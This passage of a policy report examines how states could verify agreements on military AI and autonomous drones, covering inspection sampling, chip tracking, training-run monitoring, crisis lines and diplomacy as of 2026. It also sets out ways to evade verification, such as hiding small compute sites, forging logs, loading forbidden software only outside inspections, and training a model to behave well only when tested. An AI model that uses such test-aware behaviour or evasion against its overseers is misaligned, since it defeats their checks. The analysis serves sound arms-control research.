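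Inspections raise τ, but they also limit how open a state can safely be. Above some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by attacking or building up arms with what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that level is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

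The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods and kept in the same place as other secrets. Military drones fit this description well. A drone's computer may hold maps, radio frequencies and target lists alongside the control software that inspectors want to see.

Iraq shows what can happen when states fail to solve this problem. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the Americans, who invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most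 successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count.

Better sensors do not necessarily make verification easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

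### How many drones an inspector has to check

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every attack, and 5 per cent of a large drone fleet carries software that lets the aircraft attack alone. Inspectors pick drones at random. The probability that they find at least one violation is

$$P = 1-(1-pq)^n$$

where *p* is the share of drones that break the rule, *q* is the chance that inspectors recognise a violation when they examine one, and *n* is the number of checks. For a 95 per cent chance of success they need

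$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pq)}$$

If they recognise every violation, 59 checks are enough. If they recognise only one in five, they need 299.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of a large fleet, so 59 are enough whether it has ten thousand drones or a million. But the inspectors must be able to choose from all the drones, because checks elsewhere won't find illegal ones that the state keeps in an undeclared warehouse.

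The state can also load the forbidden software only when it wants to use it. If each illegal drone carries it for a share *t* of the time, and each check takes place at a separate random moment, *pq* in the formula becomes *pqt*.

| Violations that inspectors recognise | When the illegal drones carry the software | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | Always | 59 |
| One in five | Always | 299 |
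| All | A tenth of the time | 598 |
| One in five | A tenth of the time | 2,995 |
| Any share | Never during inspections | No number is enough |

If 59 perfect checks find no violations, that is good evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the drones broke the rule that day. It is weak evidence of compliance the following week, because crews could load new software onto the whole fleet overnight. A clean inspection of missile silos stays informative for much longer, because a new silo takes months to build.

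False alarms make verification harder. If the test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of legal drones, the 299 checks will produce about three false alarms and about three real ones. An accused government could then plausibly say the test was wrong.

Sampling works better for a chip's physical circuits than for a drone's software, because the circuits cannot be rewritten after inspection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same kind of formula for a factory where inspectors test one chip in a thousand. If a cheat adds 1,000 doctored chips to production, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one.

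### What an inspector can check

An inspector can look for violations at several points between the chip factory and the battlefield. Most technical proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on the early points, where the equipment is large and expensive.

#### Chips and data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes moving AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they are switched off. According to the paper, large data centres are likely to be easy to find because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

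*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape detection. It measures size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | Good, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
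| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none from outside |

The 10 MW detection limit comes from one open-source project, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but states can also hide sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

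Sales records help to track AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Chip tracking is the most mature AI-specific tool for verifying limits at large sites, but it does not cover ordinary graphics cards.

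#### Training runs

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- Security features inside the chips keep a record of their work.
- Devices on the network cables copy the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors measure power use, and a separate trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.
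- Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff and look for contradictions.
- Intelligence agencies gather their own information.

A state could falsify its records, tamper with the chips, or design data so that a false account passes the repeat test. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three layers of verification until research on them makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but they work only if enough people know about the violation and one of them is willing to talk.

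Verification tools also have to keep up with the technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their most advanced AI work while computing power keeps growing. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which the countries paused, leaving less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last until month 18.9.

All six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A model that recognises vehicles from a cheap drone can be far smaller. ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network, takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations to train, which a single H100 can do in a few hours. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that set limits on training, and monitoring under the strictest begins at 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, more than 3,000 times what ResNet-50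 needs.

Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. Inspectors would have to monitor universities, small firms and perhaps home computers, and sampling methods have trouble telling a small violation from measurement error. Whistleblowers would also help less, since a handful of people can train a small model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes beyond computing power to cover how governments could check on research itself, but it too focuses on work that advances the most capable models.

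#### Model weights

Inspectors can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that holds a model's weights, and use it to check later whether anyone has changed the file. This tool is mature, but it doesn't show what the model does. For that, inspectors have to run the model on test cases, such as pictures of tanks, tractors and ambulances.

A state could give inspectors a harmless model and keep another for war. The second model could be easy to hide, since the weights of a model such as ResNet-50 take up about 100 megabytes and fit on a memory card. A state could also train a model to behave well only when it is being tested.

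*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers agreements on how models should behave, for example that they will not carry out a military first strike. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to check that the developer used the agreed rules. But current tests cannot measure what a model is inclined to do, and they are unlikely to work against a developer trying to deceive the inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for reading a model's internal workings do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

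#### Weapons hardware

Counting large weapons is the most mature kind of verification. The START I treaty on nuclear weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors even told apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and a detector could distinguish the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

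AI has no equivalent of those neutrons. An article in Lawfare explains that the same aircraft can be remotely controlled or autonomous, depending only on its control software. Hardware gives at most a partial clue. A drone with no radio receiver or cable cannot take a pilot's orders during flight, but a drone with a receiver may still be able to attack without a pilot.

States could instead limit the number of military drones. Aarne and Petrie think this would be relatively easy to verify, but ask how anyone could stop a government from quickly converting a large civilian fleet to military use.

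#### Software on the weapon

Inspectors who could read a drone's control software might see whether it requires a person to approve an attack. They would also see how the drone navigates, which signals it monitors and perhaps how to jam it, so the conflict between transparency and security is most severe for this kind of inspection. Reading the code may still not be enough, because a trained network's behaviour also depends on its weights.

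Armed forces have trouble checking even their own software. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* notes that legal reviews of weapons traditionally assumed that a weapon's software would behave the same way once troops had it. Systems that learn or work in networks need far more testing, and an opponent's electronic attack can make them behave in new ways. A foreign inspector with a few days and partial access will find such software harder to check than a military with full access does.

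Aarne and Petrie suggest building a secure processor into a drone's AI chip that could prove to another state that the drone requires human approval, without revealing everything else on board. They call the idea "quite speculative" and point out that a state at war might swap the chip for an unrestricted one. It may also be hard for the processor to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether that drone drops packages or bombs. This is the least mature tool, but it addresses human approval, the rule that matters most for cheap drones.

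#### Records of use

Kallenborn (2025) proposes checking after an attack, drawing on the methods investigators already use on captured and crashed drones. Investigators could examine memory chips, flight logs, and video and radio recordings. A log might show that the operator's link failed two minutes before the drone chose its target.

A state can turn off a drone's logging, or encrypt or forge the data, and an attack drone often destroys its records when it explodes. Even a surviving log might not show whether a person or the software chose the target, because a person may have approved the target before the communications link failed. Basic forensic tools exist, but they are much better at establishing where a drone flew than who or what decided to strike.

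This approach fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. They acknowledge its main drawback, that states can respond only after the damage is done. The approach's advantage is that investigators can examine wreckage on the victim's territory without entering the attacker's bases.

### The optimists' reply

Optimists believe that technology can reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Baker and colleagues describe Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their combined secret data. Inspectors could supply a test and a developer could supply its model, and the only output would be "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

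If such tests became secure, inspectors would not need access to everything that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to hide. But current chips are probably still too easy to hack, and a passed test is of little use unless the same model is later installed in the weapon.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that an agreement does not have to cover every chip, because the most powerful models are likely to pose the greatest international risks. This is a good answer to worries about a superintelligent system, but not about a hundred thousand small drones. Military planning models fall in between. Training one may take a large data centre, but a headquarters might run the finished model on a few machines that inspectors would miss.

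Fujimoto and Benz propose testing limits on computing power that apply only to military AI, so civilian developers would be unaffected. They suspect that computing power predicts risk better in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to check this. The small image recognition models used in drones are evidence against their suspicion, but it may hold for systems that plan whole campaigns.

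AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, finds that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had "everything to lose from undetected cheating" and no other way to discover it. Baker and colleagues expect that a serious AI accident or attack could push rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But a few illegal drones are much less threatening than a few hidden nuclear weapons, so governments have less reason to accept intrusive inspections for drones.

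Some treaties can tolerate more cheating, so they need fewer checks. If a treaty only needs to catch a state that breaks the rule with a fifth of its drones, inspectors who recognise one violation in five need 74 checks instead of 299. Such a treaty could work even with inspectors who miss most violations, provided the state could not change the software as soon as they left.

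## What a single command would change for inspection and crisis contact

A central command might make restraint easier, because a headquarters is far easier to find than software. If a state put all its military AI under one known organisation, other states could direct their questions, complaints and inspections there. This argument is stronger for counting drones and talking in a crisis than for checking what a drone's software does.

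### What inspectors would gain

If four services each run their own drones, a rival government that suspects a breach may complain to one and hear that another was responsible. Under section 917, one commander would lead the operational testing of all unmanned systems. Reports of failures would probably reach that commander anyway, so the command could keep a single file of incidents and use it to answer foreign governments' questions.

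A command also has bases, units and test ranges that a state can declare and satellites can photograph. Declarations make military drones easier to tell from civilian ones, because a quadcopter in a declared drone battalion is plainly military even if farmers use the same model. But a declaration does not show whether the drone can attack without a person's approval.

The value of a declaration depends on how many of the state's drones belong to the command. Ukraine's drone branch made roughly a quarter of the country's drone strikes in autumn 2026, so a list of its units would leave out most of the crews. A state could also hide illegal drones outside the command. Suppose a state has 100,000 drones, 5,000 of them illegal, and its central command holds 40,000. If 5 per cent of the command's drones are illegal, as in the rest of the fleet, 59 random checks that never miss an illegal drone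 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the state swaps the command's illegal drones for legal ones from the services until only 500 illegal drones remain there, the chance falls to 52 per cent, and it falls to zero if the state swaps them all.

### How a command could make inspection harder

Services that compete for money tend to publicise their own programmes and criticise each other's, and outsiders learn from both. A single organisation can keep its work secret more easily. The Soviet atomic directorate of 1945 was an extreme case, because other agencies could not ask about its work. A command that lobbies for drones would still advertise them, but it would be unlikely to disclose the failed tests that an inspector most needs to know about.

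Pooling also makes the command a more valuable target. A rival that broke into its networks might learn how most of the country's drones behave, or send them a false update. A list of the command's bases would help an attacker plan an air strike. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the state would have to be less open, which makes a deal less likely.

A limit on the command would also give the state a reason to move work outside it. A contractor could train the targeting model in an ordinary office, or a service could keep its own programme under another name. This would be easy in the United States, where much of the expertise and buying is already outside any command.

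Common software has a more mixed effect. If every drone runs the same approved program, inspectors have one version to study instead of dozens and can compare its digital fingerprint across the fleet. But an inspector who reads the program in one drone learns about all the others, including those the treaty does not cover.

| Effect of a command | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Declared units and sites | Higher for vehicles and bases, unchanged for software | Unchanged |
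| One responsible officer and incident file | Slightly higher, if the officer shares the file | Unchanged |
| Tighter secrecy | Lower | Unchanged |
| A more valuable target | Unchanged, but openness costs more | Unchanged |
| Work moved to firms or services | Lower | Higher |
| Common software in every weapon | Unchanged | Higher |

A small command that kept all autonomous weapons in a few special units could lower integration. AUTOWARCOM has nearly the opposite mission, which is to supply unmanned systems in large numbers. It would probably make American drones easier to count, but it would also increase the risk of showing American software to anyone.

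### Earlier agreements between known organisations

#### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to discuss them.

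The agreement did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because a captain could see when another ship broke the rules. Both navies wanted to avoid losing ships by accident. They also dealt with each other directly, so the talks continued through most of the political crises of the following years. The rules did little about submerged submarines, which were much harder to see.

Drones meet only some of these conditions. A ship's crew can see a drone approach but can't tell whether a pilot or a program is steering it, and career penalties for a collision would not deter a program. A rule that drones must keep a certain distance from crewed ships would suit this model well because radar can measure distance. A rule requiring human approval would not, because the ship's crew could not check whether anyone had given it.

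#### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up two offices, in Washington and Moscow, that exchange standard messages around the clock. The American office is part of the State Department, and the Russian one is part of the defence ministry. Their staff send notices of missile launches and data required by treaties. They do not negotiate in a crisis, because the leaders have a separate hotline for that.

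The centres worked because the treaties specified what each side had to report and when. Each government could also check many messages, since its own satellites and radars would detect a missile launch. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Governments have not agreed on a similar list of events to report for military AI, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a reported software fault occurred.

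#### Declarations under the strategic arms treaties

The START treaties required each side to declare its missile bases and how many missiles and launchers each one held. New START gave every missile and heavy bomber its own identification number and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a declared base and compare what they found with the declaration. This worked because the weapons were large, few and slow to move or change, whereas drones are numerous and their software can change overnight.

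The treaties worked even though the United States divided its declared weapons between the Air Force and the Navy. A treaty needs a government that can list its weapons and open its bases. A single command may make this more convenient, but it is not required. Two countries can also have a reliable point of contact without putting any forces under it, as the risk reduction centres show.

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026). The United States and Russia would therefore have to negotiate limits on military AI without the inspections that once gave them practice.

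### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Its expert group spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but also describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which a tester or crash investigator would most want to examine.

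An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gave outsiders no right of inspection. It would have had each state investigate its own incidents and test its own weapons, and it encouraged states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews. Even the adopted elements are not binding, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

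The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions need consensus. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The few opponents include states with some of the most advanced weapons.

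The summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, have lost support. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its 20 principles on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories. More than 60 states endorsed the second summit's document, and the new one is the first that neither the United States nor China has endorsed, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. Pakistan signed, but its rival India did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less.

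The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, trained operators, thorough testing and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had joined, mostly American allies and partners.

American and Chinese contacts have been irregular. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The quoted texts from the two governments are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

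When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. It has no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their joint declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

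| Process | Who has joined | Is anything checked? |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert group and review conference | 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia | No, there is no instrument yet |
| 2026 military AI summit | 45 states, without the United States, China or Russia | No |
| US political declaration | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | No, states only publish information about themselves |
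| 2024 statement on nuclear decisions | United States and China | No |
| 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | No |
| 2026 declaration on nuclear risks | United States, China and Russia | No |

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". States could still take smaller steps that need little or no inspection.

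### Notice before founding or enlarging a command

In 1975 European states agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of large military manoeuvres, and in 1986 they extended this to 42 days and allowed some inspections. A similar rule could require a government to tell its rivals in advance about a new command's mission, staff and budget, and about the existing offices it would absorb.

The effect would depend on what the notice contained. In the earlier example, seeing a new command raised an observer's estimate that a rival leads in military AI from 30 to 39 per cent. Suppose 70 per cent of leading states give a new command many additional people and weapons, and 20 per cent of the others do. A notice showing that the rival is only regrouping existing offices would then lower the estimate from 39 to 19 per cent, while a notice of large additions would raise it to 69 per cent. These percentages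 assume that the notice is true, so the government would need to include details that others can check, such as published budgets or visible construction.

Notice could therefore calm rivals about a reorganisation, but not about a real build-up. It is also the most likely of the three steps to encourage copying, because officers elsewhere who want their own command could cite an official foreign document. American notice would add little to this risk, since Hegseth announced AUTOWARCOM a year before its planned start. China would give up more secrecy and so has less reason to agree.

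### An exchange of testing rules

Two commands could tell each other how they test autonomous weapons without revealing the results. For example, they might explain how they check that a drone stops when ordered to, or what it does when it loses its radio link. The Pentagon could begin with its public 2023 directive, which requires realistic testing and senior review of autonomous weapons. A 2025 Brazilian working paper, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), proposes a technical standard as a basis for confidence-building measures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would probably concern mainly commercial models, but the same officials could add military ones later.

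It would be welcome if rivals copied each other's safety measures. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install its own. Similarly, both sides would be safer if a rival copied a good test for runaway drones.

The exchange would still have to leave out a lot. From a list of the jamming signals used in a test, an opponent could learn which signals the drone may not withstand. Better testing also makes weapons more effective, so some officers will see the exchange as help for the enemy. Neither side could be sure that the other would follow its own rules in wartime. The exchange would probably reduce accidents but increase trust only modestly. A single command would help if it actually controlled testing, because its rules would then apply to every service.

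### An incident line between commands

By 17 November neither the American nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff their incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The fund manager Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times what would count as an incident, for example a stolen model or an intrusion that used AI. The channel was also a response to worries about civilian AI agents that break into computer systems, and the head of a drone command might know nothing about such a case.

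Militaries could use a separate line when drones stray across a border or attack the wrong target. A denial alone would achieve little, because an attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a swarm crossing its border is a deliberate attack. If 99 per cent of innocent commanders and 90 per cent of attackers would deny hostile intent, a denial lowers the estimate only to 28 per cent.

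An action that an attacker would rather avoid is much more convincing. Suppose the government asks the other side to turn the swarm around within ten minutes, and 80 per cent of innocent commanders but only 10 per cent of attackers do so. The estimated chance of an attack falls to 5 per cent if the swarm turns around and rises to 66 per cent if it does not. An innocent commander who has lost contact with the drones would look like an attacker, so a line between commands is most useful when the drones keep a working recall signal.

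The officer at the other end also needs the authority to give that order. Under section 917, regional commanders would normally direct the drones, so China would need to reach Indo-Pacific Command in a crisis over Taiwan. The central command could explain a fault or help to stop a faulty update, but it could not always recall the swarm. If the line ended only at AUTOWARCOM, its staff might take minutes to find the right headquarters.

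Even a call to the right officer can go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chinese officials have long suspected that such contacts mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China did not continue the talks because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine messages about exercises and test flights could create one, much as yearly meetings between the American and Soviet navies did after 1972.

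Of the three steps, an incident line has the best chance of calming a rival during a confrontation. It need not lead to copying unless the United States insists on speaking to an equivalent command. China has no such command, and an American demand for one would give Chinese officers a good argument for creating it. The two governments could avoid this by letting each side choose which office it uses, as Washington and Moscow did in 1987.
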